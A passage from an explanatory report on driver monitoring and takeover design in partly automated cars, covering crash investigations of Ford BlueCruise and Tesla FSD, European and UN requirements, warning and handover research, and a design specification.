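| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 0 s | 1.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 0 s | 3.0 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 0 s | 4.0 s |

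The driver looked at the screen for four of the five seconds, but the timer never passed 1.6 seconds within the recording. (His first look may have begun before the recording did.) A 0.2-second look at the road, which is a single reading, was enough to reset it. The system therefore classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert. In principle, a driver could have looked away from the road for more than nine-tenths of a journey without triggering an alert.

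All three of his looks at the screen were shorter than two seconds, the longest glance that American guidelines for in-car screens recommend, but he saw too little of the road between them. When he looked up 3.6 seconds before impact, the Honda was 120 metres away, and he could still have stopped if he had braked within about 1.2 seconds. He looked at the road for only a third of that time. When he next looked up, the Honda was 53 metres away, too close for him to stop.

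A glance of 0.4 seconds can be enough to spot danger, but mostly for people who expect it. In laboratory experiments cited by the NTSB, people recognised hazards in video clips of less than half a second when half of the clips contained one. When only one clip in a hundred did, they missed 57 percent of the hazards. A nearly empty motorway at night is much more like the second experiment, because hazards there are rare. Longer glances away from the road also slow drivers' responses. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond to a hazard, compared with 1.5 seconds for those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds. They also crashed more often than the second group, which had no crashes.

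### Would a stricter rule have caught it?

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, has a rule for this pattern. To earn its top ratings, a car must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within any thirty, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The protocol dates from October 2025, after the crash, so applying the rule to the crash tests the rule rather than Ford's compliance.

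The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before impact, well over the limit. This total combines the four seconds in the table with two long looks away that set off alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Each of those looks lasted at least five seconds, and possibly eight, because a driver who is looking at the instrument panel gets a silent warning first and an audible one three seconds later.

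That total includes some time before the final thirty seconds. An alert comes at the end of the look away that triggers it, so the one behind the first alert began 34 to 37 seconds before impact, and only its last second is certain to fall within the final thirty. Counting only the time that the data place within those thirty seconds, he looked away for 10 to 13 seconds. The true figure could be higher, because he may have kept looking away after each alert, and the data do not show glances too short to trigger one. Even 10 seconds reaches Euro NCAP's limit.

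If nothing had reset the count, the two long looks would have brought it to ten seconds no later than 8 seconds before impact, when Ford's second alert sounded, and perhaps as early as 14 seconds before impact. But at least 13 seconds passed between the two looks, and nobody knows where the driver was looking for most of that time. Watching the road for two seconds would have restarted the count, and he might then have hit the Honda before the count reached ten again.

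Euro NCAP's three-second limit for a single look away would have brought the second alert forward by at least two seconds, to ten or more seconds before impact. It's less clear that this would have saved anyone, because the driver did get an alert 8 seconds before impact, when the Honda was 267 metres ahead and in plain view, and he went back to the screen. A more useful difference is that Euro NCAP's rule would not have counted his three brief looks at the road as renewed attention. A car that still classed him as distracted could have made its warnings stronger or begun to slow down.

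Other questions remain open. Investigators could not determine why the module that should have stored the view ahead saved nothing. The only picture of the driver shows one eye apparently closed and the other half open, which could be a blink, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. He told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", and may well have believed it. Two crashes also cannot show how often drivers look away like this and arrive safely, and without knowing that, nobody can estimate how many crashes a stricter rule would prevent.

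### What regulators and testers require

The differences between Ford's 2022 system and Euro NCAP's criteria are large:

| | Ford Mach-E, 2022 | Euro NCAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest single look away before an alert | 5 s | 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | 10 s in total within 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Phone in the driver's line of sight | Not detected | Car must detect phone use, including a phone held up at the wheel |

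Euro NCAP can only withhold a good rating, but European Union law has required a distraction warning in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The car must monitor the driver's gaze and warn of distraction, whether the driver or the automation is steering.

UN Regulation 171 makes driver monitoring a condition of approval for Level 2 systems in the countries that apply it. The car has to check that the driver remains engaged. If the driver does not respond to its warnings, it has to strengthen them and eventually bring itself to a stop. A carmaker selling in Europe therefore faces separate demands for the car, its Level 2 system and its safety rating.

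The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), funded by American insurers, has rated Level 2 systems since 2024. It tests how accurately the car tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects that the driver is holding something like a phone, and how well it resists attempts to fool it. Such ratings are still new, and the IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports have reached different verdicts on some of the same cars, though both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its competitors.

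The NTSB investigates crashes and can only recommend changes. In 2020 it asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, to develop a standard with SAE International. NHTSA said that SAE showed little interest. NHTSA continued its own research and presented first results in November 2025. In letters of April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require monitoring that adds up short glances, distinguishes the road from an object in front of the driver's eyes, and repeats its alerts often enough to limit the time spent looking away. It asked Ford to make the same changes in new vehicles, but not in cars already on the road.

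Progress on detecting alcohol has been even slower. In 2021 Congress gave the government three years to require technology to prevent impaired driving in all new cars, but the deadline passed in November 2024 without a rule. NHTSA planned to finish analysing the public comments by November 2026 and had set no date for the next step. A system that measured alcohol might have kept the Philadelphia driver from setting off. A gaze camera might not have stopped her, because her eyes were open and pointing forward.

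### Tesla's move from the wheel to the camera

Tesla sells two Level 2 systems. Autopilot steers and controls speed within a lane, and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also changes lanes and obeys traffic signals. Tesla at first checked whether drivers were paying attention by measuring the force of their hands on the steering wheel, the method in use at the time of the Williston crash. It now also uses a camera above the rear-view mirror to track where the driver is looking.

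Regulators pressed for better monitoring after a series of crashes. NHTSA analyzed Autopilot and identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. It concluded that the system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. In 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had on American roads, and updated their software with more prominent controls and more alerts.

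In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). It concerned 2,031,220 cars and covered misuse, mode confusion and use on unsuitable roads. Investigators could not identify significant differences in the attention warnings before and after the recall, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *NHTSA requests detailed data from Tesla on effectiveness of Autopilot OTA recall*. More warnings were part of the update's purpose, though this finding doesn't prove that the update had no effect on drivers.

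In 2025, a dispute arose over what a car should do after detecting a problem with the driver. Tesla had begun showing drivers messages such as "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Tesla that these messages could encourage people to use FSD when they were unfit to supervise it. She also asked how the messages fitted with Tesla's manuals, which require hands on the wheel and constant attention, and with public statements that a coming update would reduce the need for attention.

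Tesla's message has some merit. A drowsy person steering by hand may drift off the road within seconds, while FSD would probably keep the car in its lane. If the driver is going to carry on anyway, the next few kilometres may be safer with the automation on. But the automation also makes it easier to carry on, and it gives the driver a duller task that is harder to do when sleepy. A message telling the driver to stop and rest would avoid this problem, and the car could still help with the steering until the next exit.

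Topka asked for an answer by 30 September 2025, and none has become public. Tesla may still have replied. Its answer to an earlier email in the same investigation is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Similarly, Europe approved FSD based on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed, according to Popa (2026) in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*.

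In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, raised the drowsiness message in a letter to the transport secretary. He cited an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of people apparently asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. His office's press release, *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), lists his questions, including how well the cabin camera works when something interferes with its view and what findings would lead the regulator to order a recall. Tesla and the two agencies did not immediately comment, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Krishnamoorthi wanted a written reply by the end of September, but no reply is known.

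The videos are poor evidence of how often drivers fall asleep. People post what will attract attention, some may be pretending, and nobody has counted the journeys on which an alert from the camera system woke the driver. The videos do suggest that a car can keep going for some time with a driver who appears to be asleep. Some drivers also told NBC that they had found ways round the camera. Someone determined enough can defeat any monitoring system, so a manufacturer has to watch for signs of this in cars on the road and treat a camera that cannot see the driver as a reason to end automated driving.

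On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, past cones and flares, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The 22-year-old driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). If his account is correct, the driver monitoring failed at one of its most basic tasks.

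Tesla changed its monitoring again in November with version 15 of FSD. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the new version can track attention more often when the driver is wearing a hat or sunglasses, and it is less strict in the driving profiles that allow higher speeds. The first change is an improvement, but the second is hard to justify on safety grounds because a faster car travels farther during each glance away.

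Tesla also says that version 15 has improved the rate of critical interventions by a factor of 25. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) points out that the company has not defined these interventions or published the comparison behind the figure. The driver still has to watch the road at all times, which would be harder if critical interventions really had become rarer.

### False alarms, annoyance and privacy

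A stricter system will catch more distracted drivers but will also bother more drivers who are paying attention. Drivers sometimes have good reason to look away from the windscreen, such as to check the mirrors before changing lanes or to see on the instrument panel whether the automation is on.

Because most drivers are attentive most of the time, even a fairly accurate system can give mostly false alarms. Suppose a car assesses its driver every 30 seconds, or 120 times an hour, and the driver is dangerously inattentive in 2 percent of these periods. Suppose also that the system catches 90 percent of the inattentive periods and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It will then give about two correct warnings and six false ones an hour. To make half of the warnings correct, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to below 2 percent.

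Drivers who get many warnings learn to respond to the warning instead of watching the road. In a study of everyday driving that the NTSB cites, people using a hands-on Level 2 system got a first warning to hold the wheel every 5.1 kilometres on average, or about every three minutes at 110 km/h. Some of these drivers may have been holding the wheel too lightly for the sensor. Others probably took their hands off and used the warning as a reminder to put them back. In either case, the warning no longer signals that anything is wrong. Frequent warnings also annoy customers, which may be why Tesla has advertised fewer "nags" as an improvement.

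Filming a driver's face raises the question of who can see the recordings. Ford requires drivers to agree to share data when they first activate BlueCruise, but they can withdraw later and keep the feature. One of Ford's programmes takes a random sample of cars and collects the time, the speed, whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether an alert is active. The monitoring module itself stores data only after an event such as a crash or sudden braking, when it saves a few seconds of data and one picture.

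Privacy and safety conflict less here than one might expect. A car can process the video on board, discard it, and keep a short log of gaze directions in case of a crash. Thirty seconds at five readings a second comes to 150 entries, each naming a zone such as "windscreen" or "centre screen". Such a log could have resolved the main uncertainty in San Antonio without any more pictures. In Philadelphia, though, without the picture investigators would have had only a record of a driver watching the road.

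### What a car can do besides warn

If the driver ignores the warnings, the car can slow down. Ford's system starts with a visual warning, then adds a chime, then switches to a continuous sound with a vibration, and finally brakes to about 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane markings. This helps if the driver has fallen asleep or become ill, but it would not have helped in either crash, because both drivers had done enough to keep the system from reaching that stage. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, so braking is better left until last.

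The car can also lock the feature for the rest of the journey after repeated warnings. A driver who wants to text then loses the feature that made texting seem safe. But locking it is dangerous when the driver is drowsy, because someone who has just proved unfit to do part of the driving must then do all of it. A better design would lock out phone users at the next safe opportunity and guide drowsy drivers to a place where they can stop.

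On 17 November 2026, Tesla began to distribute an update that lets some cars switch on FSD by themselves to avoid a collision when a person driving by hand is not paying enough attention, for example because they have turned round to reach for something on the back seat. According to Tesla Mag's *« Pas suffisamment attentif »* (2026), the car tries to get to safety and then continues driving. The intervention could well prevent crashes, but continuing to drive afterwards is more questionable, because a driver who was not watching the road is now supervising a Level 2 system that they did not switch on.

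The car can also limit what its driving system offers, which does not require judging whether the driver is paying attention. Ford allows hands-free driving only on motorways that it has mapped, and the NTSB considers this a real safeguard, but other settings undermined it. Drivers could use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off or without the function that adjusts the car's speed to the limit. Even with that function on, they could set a cruising speed 32 km/h over the limit, which in Philadelphia would have allowed 105 km/h through the roadworks. The hands-on version of BlueCruise worked at up to 182 km/h, far above the speeds at which anyone had tested the emergency braking.

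The NTSB has asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active and to allow less speeding. It has also asked the US transport department for guidelines that tie the top speed of Level 2 systems to the capabilities of the whole car. For the 2022 Mach-E, the obvious limit would have been 105 km/h, because its cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles above that speed, but hands-free BlueCruise ran at up to 129 km/h. A lower limit would not have guaranteed that the car detected the Honda, but it would have given the car and the driver more time.

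Steering design can also keep drivers involved. Some Level 2 systems let the driver steer along with the automation without switching it off, and hold the lane a little less precisely as a result. Research cited by the NTSB found that drivers of these cars stay more engaged, apparently because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. Hands-free driving removes this benefit because the driver isn't touching the wheel.

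## Designing the displays, the warnings and the handover

A driver monitoring system can detect where drivers are looking, but not whether they know what their job is at that moment. Drivers learn that from the car's displays and warnings. During the drive, the car shows them a display and may give them cues about the road ahead. When it reaches a limit, it issues a takeover request, and the driver takes back control of steering and speed.

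### Showing the user what their job is

Mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which automation is active, happens easily when two modes feel alike. For example, a car might offer Level 3 in traffic jams and Level 2 at higher speeds. The user reads email in a jam until the traffic clears and the car issues a takeover request. They take the wheel, speed up and switch on the Level 2 assistant. The car steers and keeps its distance just as it did in the jam. If the only visible difference is the colour of a small symbol, the user may go back to their email, and the car's driving will not reveal the mistake until it meets something it cannot handle.

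A driver can be just as mistaken when the mode stays the same but the system can no longer do its job. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA wrote to Tesla about nine crashes in poor visibility in which the cars were using FSD. The agency said the drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. A display therefore has to make both the state of the car and the driver's duty clear. However, NHTSA inferred the confusion from the circumstances of the crashes, and a driver who wasn't looking could have crashed in much the same way. Crash reports also leave out drivers who misread the display but didn't crash.

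A display is safer when it shows what the occupant must or may do instead of the system's name. "Watch the road" and "You may look away" are hard to misunderstand, whereas "hands-free" leaves unclear whether the occupant must watch the road. The message also has to appear where the occupant is looking, because someone watching a film on the centre screen won't see a symbol on the instrument panel.

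The car should signal a change of mode more prominently than it displays the current mode. If the new mode demands more of the person, the car should make a sound when the mode changes. If it demands less, the person should have to select it deliberately, as UN Regulation 157 requires for Level 3. Tesla's November update doesn't follow this principle, because it lets FSD switch itself on in an emergency.

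Some displays also show what the car is about to do. Version 15 of FSD adds a live picture of the surroundings with the car's planned path, according to the release notes published by Teslarati. This could help drivers like those in Victor and colleagues' experiments, who saw the obstacle but expected the car to avoid it. A planned path running through a stopped vehicle would show them that the car wasn't going to avoid it. But they would have to look at the screen instead of the vehicle, with perhaps three seconds left. The picture also relies on the car's own perception, so it may leave out a vehicle that the cameras have missed. Such a display is more useful for learning how the car behaves on a quiet road than for catching its mistakes.

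### Keeping an occupied person roughly aware of the road

A Level 3 user playing a game could still receive occasional information about the road, provided it leaves their eyes and ears free. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021), a doctoral thesis at Rice University, tested whether vibrations on the arm could convey this information. The idea comes from multiple resource theory, which holds that two tasks interfere less when they use different senses.

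Pandey first asked 14 students to identify seven vibration patterns while playing Fruit Ninja, a phone game in which the player swipes at flying fruit. Pandey kept the five patterns they recognised best, which they identified about 86 percent of the time on average with the device chosen for the main experiment. In that experiment, 134 students aged 18 to 24 played the same game in front of a video of a Level 4 drive, at a desk with an unconnected steering wheel. Half wore an armband with two small vibrating motors and had learned which pattern meant an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road or a closed road. The others had memorised the list of events but felt no vibrations. Each cue came 25 seconds before the event, and participants answered questions about the road either during the drive or afterwards.

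| | With vibrations | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events identified, out of five | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Looks up at the road | 36 | 134 |
| Average game score | 120 | 109 |

The difference in game scores was not statistically significant, and participants gave the vibrations about 2 out of 5 for disruptiveness.

The students clearly understood the vibrations, but it is less clear whether they knew what was happening on the road. Each pattern stood for an event, and one of the questions was to name the event, so students could answer it just by recognising the pattern. For those questioned during the drive, the screen went blank 20 seconds before the event, so they answered before there was anything to see. Nobody had to take over, so the study did not test whether the cues would improve a takeover.

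Pandey treats the drop in looks at the road as a benefit because the participants could play undisturbed. It is a benefit for a Level 4 passenger, but a Level 3 user who looks up less often will know less about the surrounding traffic, and none of the five patterns conveyed information about it. At Level 2, a cue that encourages people to look away would be dangerous.

Participants also confused the pattern for roadworks with the one for an animal on the road, and they answered fewer questions about the roadworks correctly. A driver who feels a vibration once a month will probably remember less than a student who has just practised for ten minutes. One pattern that means "look up when you can" would be easier to remember than five, and it would encourage the glance that the armband replaced.

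### Getting the person's attention

A takeover request has to reach someone whose eyes, ears or hands may be busy. A light works only if it is within view. A sound works wherever the person is looking, unless they are wearing headphones, and a vibrating seat works even then. A sound also gets a faster response than a visual signal alone. Pandey reviews two experiments that compared light, sound and vibration in every combination. In both, takeovers were worst with visual signals alone, and in one they were best with all three combined. Warnings that use more of the senses also feel more urgent and more annoying, so the full combination is best kept for requests that need an immediate response.

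Speech can give the reason for a takeover request, which a tone cannot. But "stopped vehicle ahead, take over" takes about two seconds to say, which is most of the time an average takeover takes. Speech therefore suits a planned handover, such as at a motorway exit, while an urgent request should begin with a tone and a vibration.

For a planned handover, the car can also split the request into an early notice and a later instruction to act. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes an experiment that varied the interval between the two. People preferred seven seconds, which gave them time to take in the traffic. With nine seconds, they paid more attention to their previous activity. The early notice seems to lose its effect if the instruction doesn't follow soon. When a hazard appears suddenly, there is no time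 for two stages, and the first signal should be the strongest.

The car should also pause any film or game on its own screens when it issues the request, as UN Regulation 157 requires, so that the user is not distracted from the road. The car cannot pause a phone that isn't connected to it, and many phone users in the British Department for Transport's experiment kept using theirs as they began to drive. A manufacturer can make this less likely by letting people read and write messages on the car's own screen. The software should save unfinished messages automatically, so that users have less reason to finish them before taking over.

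### Why extra information has not helped

Guidance such as an arrow towards the free lane or a marker on the hazard may not help a person who has just looked up. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020) combined 51 experiments from 48 articles, and the information support in these experiments had no effect on how quickly or how well people took over. Non-driving activities made takeovers worse, especially activities that made the same kinds of demands as driving, and there was weak evidence that short time budgets did too. The analysis covers only Level 3, as Shi and Bengler note.

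Some designs may still help, since a helpful display and a harmful one can cancel each other out in this average. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies of Levels 2 and 3, links head-up displays, which project information onto the windscreen, to takeover times that are 14.8 percent shorter. That would cut about 0.4 seconds from an average takeover. But it also links shorter takeovers to harder braking and steering, more wandering in the lane and somewhat more crashes. Urgent situations could cause both the faster takeovers and the crashes, so this does not prove that speed does harm. Still, a shorter takeover time is not enough to show that a display makes people safer.

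Timing probably explains the poor results. In the first second or two, the person needs to watch the road, and a new display gives them something else to look at. Better support would come before the request or use another sense, and it would provide information that the person can't get by looking ahead. One experiment that Pandey reviews used a seat that vibrated to show where vehicles were approaching from behind. Drivers who had to change lanes immediately after taking over responded faster and checked their mirrors more systematically. In another experiment, the request itself was a vibration that moved across the seat to indicate a direction, and drivers reached the wheel later than with a vibration that stayed in one place. People may be able to use directional information while they wait but find it a burden once they have to act.

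The advice must also be correct. A car often hands over control because it cannot interpret the scene, and in that case its arrow towards a free lane may be wrong. It would be safer for the car to show only what it has reliably detected, such as a vehicle in the blind spot, and leave the choice of manoeuvre to the driver.

Weaver and DeLucia concluded that designers should concentrate on giving people more time while the automation is still driving.

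### Giving a busy driver more time

A fixed time budget gives someone listening to music and someone typing on a phone the same number of seconds to take over. With an adaptive budget, the car predicts how long each person will need and adds a buffer for the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues studied how long that buffer should be. In a simulator, 57 people rode at 100 km/h while doing a memory task with a moving blue box. The car signalled them to take over and steer round a crash in their lane seven seconds before they would reach it. Each person did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of memory-task difficulty.

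Nobody crashed. In denser traffic, people felt shorter of time, braked harder and steered more sharply. A harder memory task made them less satisfied and brought them closer to the obstacle, but they did not feel that they needed more time. Takeovers were smoothest when five or six seconds remained after the person had taken control. After each drive, the participants said how much more or less time they would have liked, and Liang and colleagues turned the answers into a rule:

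time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer added to the predicted takeover time is 6.35 seconds if that time is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. Someone predicted to take two seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and someone predicted to take four would get 9.30. The rule matched what people said they wanted better than a fixed seven seconds did, with an average error 13 percent smaller.

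The experiment does not show that people who take over more slowly would drive as smoothly if they had the same buffer. The time budget was always seven seconds, so the buffer was whatever time remained after a person took over. Those with five or six seconds left had taken over within two, and they may have been better drivers or had an easier road. The participants also never experienced an adaptive budget.

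The rule can also give less time to a person who is predicted to need more. Someone with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, but someone with 3.1 gets only 8.40. Liang and colleagues avoided this drop by also fitting a straight line to the preferred time budgets. The line sets the budget at 0.86 times the takeover time plus 6.14 seconds, which is 7.9 seconds for a two-second takeover and 9.6 for a four-second one.

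A car can give its user more time to take over by driving more slowly before a hazard appears. If it recognises a stopped vehicle at 200 metres, it can give 8.35 seconds' warning at speeds up to 86 km/h, and 9.30 seconds' at speeds up to 77 km/h. The car could therefore slow down a little when its user picks up a phone and speed up again when they put it away.

The car can also learn of the hazard sooner if it communicates with other vehicles and roadside equipment, as Weaver and DeLucia recommend. A broken-down car that sent out its position could give a car one kilometre away 36 seconds' notice at 100 km/h, far more than any sensor on the approaching car could provide. This works only if something can report the hazard, and a fallen ladder cannot report itself. More warning also has a drawback, since the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* notes that time budgets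 that are too long make drivers less alert. The two-stage request is one way around this, because the instruction to act still comes close to the event.

### Predicting whether the person is ready

An adaptive budget depends on predicting takeover time well. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of readiness in a simulator where people had to take over to respond to either a moving pedestrian or a stationary crash. Participants had no other task, were having a conversation, or were holding information in memory. The researchers recorded steering, braking, heart rate, skin conductance and activity in the front of the brain.

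The type of hazard had the largest effect on how people drove. They made longer and more variable manoeuvres in response to pedestrians, and quicker and steadier ones in response to the crash. The secondary tasks had smaller effects on driving, and the bodily measures did not vary consistently with the tasks. Liang and colleagues similarly found that traffic affected people's driving more than the memory task did.

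The occupant's activity affects how quickly they can take over. Holding a device slows takeovers considerably, while a conversation leaves the hands and eyes free. These results suggest that a car should predict readiness from what the person is holding, where they are looking and what they will soon have to do on the road. A cabin camera and the car's sensors can supply much of this information. Brain and skin sensors would be harder to fit, and the evidence for adding them is weak.

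The car will sometimes misjudge how ready someone is to take over. Overestimating is worse, because the request then comes too late, while underestimating only costs a little speed or brings the request earlier than necessary. The car should therefore use a cautious estimate for each person, such as the time within which they would respond in 99 of 100 cases, and have a minimal risk manoeuvre ready for the remaining case.

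### Handing over the steering

The transfer itself can be as abrupt as a switch, or the car can let go in steps. A careful transfer might run as follows:

1. The car issues the request and keeps driving.
2. It checks that the user has their hands on the wheel and is looking at the road.
3. It reduces its own steering force over a second or two as the user begins to steer.
4. It confirms with a distinct sound and a change of display that the user is now driving.
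5. It keeps emergency braking and other collision avoidance switched on.

The second step, which resembles a rule in UN Regulation 157, prevents the car from giving up control just because someone brushes the wheel. But a person who passes this check may still not be ready, since Sun and colleagues describe such signs as only weakly related to a safe takeover. The car could wait until the driver has looked at the road for longer, or has checked the mirrors if the next manoeuvre is a lane change. It should not make a driver who is braking or steering firmly wait for the check, unless the driver's action would itself cause a crash.

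When there is no hurry, the user should choose when to take over. Pandey reports a study by Eriksson and Stanton in which people who took over at their own pace drove better afterwards than people who had to keep to the system's. A car approaching its exit can give the user about a minute to take over, and begin an urgent request only if the user hasn't done so when most of that time has passed.

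Reducing the steering force gradually can help because people steer badly just after a takeover, and removing support suddenly can make this worse. In another experiment that Pandey describes, continuous steering support improved lane keeping but disturbed drivers' steering when it switched off. A gradual release is also dangerous, because the driver may briefly leave the steering to the car while the car leaves it to the driver, so the release has to be short and end with an unmistakable signal. Regulation 157's ban on Level 2 steering after a takeover also limits how long the release can last.

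If the user looks back at the phone during the transfer, the car should keep control and continue towards a minimal risk manoeuvre. Designers should test this case in particular, because a system that completes the handover as soon as the user grips the wheel will give control to someone who is no longer watching the road.

### Steering together

A Level 2 car can avoid much of the handover problem if the driver never stops steering. With shared steering, a motor gently pushes the wheel towards the path the car has calculated, and the driver can overrule it. The driver's hands stay on the wheel, so they can feel a mistake by the car as well as see it.

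Pandey gives figures from an experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers had to avoid obstacles 1.4 seconds away:

| Who was steering | Obstacles hit |
| --- | --- |
| Driver alone | 21.2% |
| Driver and working shared steering | 15.2% |
| Driver and faulty shared steering | 64.7% |
| Faulty full automation | 100% |

When the system failed, drivers who were steering with it still avoided about a third of the obstacles, whereas fully automated cars hit them all. But these drivers did far worse than people steering alone, because they had to work against the motor or had come to rely on it. Compared with steering alone, shared steering raised the share of obstacles avoided by six percentage points when it worked and lowered it by 43.5 points when it failed. For obstacles like these, it would therefore be worse than no support if it failed more than about 12 percent of the time. A production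 system should fail far less often than that, though failures may cluster in the hardest situations.

The push on the wheel has to be strong enough to help the driver, but not so strong that they have to fight it when the car is wrong. Pandey mentions a study of older drivers in which the support improved cornering but also increased the steering forces, and the researchers planned to adjust those forces. Shared steering cannot help a Level 3 user who is holding a book, except in the seconds when the car is handing over control.

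### When the car detects its own failure too late

All of these warnings depend on the car detecting that it needs help. NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility concerns crashes in which, according to the agency, the car detected this too late or not at all.

FSD relies entirely on cameras to see the road. In 2021 Tesla began phasing out radar in its cars and added software, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, to recognise when the cameras could no longer see well enough. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024, after four crashes, and had identified nine, one of them fatal, by the time it published its findings in March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that the software had not detected common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records showed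 further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h when low sun blinds its cameras, seven seconds before it would reach a stationary vehicle. If the software takes five seconds to recognise the problem and sound an alert, the driver has two seconds left, which is less than the average takeover time and leaves no time to brake. A louder alert or a clearer display would not recover the time lost before the alert sounded.

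The delay is hard to remove because the same cameras have to detect both the hazard and their own failure. A dazzled camera may produce much the same image whether or not there is a vehicle on the road. A second kind of sensor, such as radar, can reveal the problem when its readings disagree with the camera's. Tesla has given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and the agency has asked for the messages and test records behind it. A car can anticipate some of these conditions, since the sun's position and the road's direction are known in advance. It can also slow down as visibility drops, as a careful driver does in fog, which reduces the harm even if the alert comes late.

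Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, the company said that a new way of processing camera data eliminates the effect of glare. When NHTSA published its findings, it did not know when Tesla had introduced the new processing or in which cars.

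In 2024 Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked what testing supported the change. Tesla may have wanted to avoid alarming drivers needlessly, but the change left the alert purely visual, and people respond most slowly to purely visual signals. Nobody has shown that the change contributed to any of the nine crashes.

When alerts usually come in time, a missing one can be more dangerous, because drivers come to wait for alerts even though they are supposed to be watching the road. Pandey cites an experiment in which drivers using automation responded to critical events much later than people driving by hand. The researchers suggested that the drivers using automation may have been waiting for the alert to sound.

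Nine crashes among millions of cars do not show whether FSD crashes more often in glare than people do. The true number may be higher, because NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The case now covers an estimated 3.2 million cars, according to Digital Trends. In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to complete eight of them, including those on the crashes and on the alerts drivers receive. By early December, NHTSA had neither ordered a recall nor closed the case.

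### A specification for designers

The figures below are starting points for testing, since most come from simulators.

| Requirement | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Display the person's duty where they are looking, and mark any loss of capability with a sound. | NHTSA found signs that drivers in nine crashes did not know that FSD was impaired or that they had to act. |
| Use few cues about the road ahead, and only where the person may look away. | Pandey's participants confused two of five vibration patterns and looked up far less often. |
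| Issue requests by sound and vibration as well as light, and pause the car's own screens. | Zhang and colleagues found a sound 1.41 seconds faster than a visual signal alone. Regulation 157 requires the pause. |
| For planned handovers, give a notice about seven seconds before the instruction to act. | People preferred this interval in an experiment described by Liang and colleagues. |
| Allow the predicted takeover time plus at least five seconds, and lower the speed if the sensors cannot provide it. | Takeovers were smoothest with five or six seconds left, but Liang and colleagues did not test an adaptive budget on drivers. |
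| Give extra information before the request, and only if the car has reliably detected it. | Weaver and DeLucia found no benefit from the support then in use. Seat cues about traffic behind helped in one experiment. |
| Let go only when hands and eyes are in place, reduce the steering force gradually, and keep collision avoidance on. | Merat and colleagues found steering unsteady after a takeover, and an experiment that Pandey describes found it disturbed when support switched off. |
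| At Level 2, let the driver steer along with the car. | Drivers avoided about a third of obstacles when shared steering failed, and none when full automation did. |
| Measure the delay between losing sight of the road and alerting the driver, and subtract it from the time budget. | NHTSA found that FSD gave some alerts only immediately before the crash, or none at all. |

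## Teaching people what the automation can and cannot do

How drivers respond to even a well-designed display depends on what they already believe about the car. Surveys suggest that many owners of Level 2 cars think their cars drive themselves, and someone who bought a car believing this may dismiss "watch the road" as a legal disclaimer.

### What owners and the public believe

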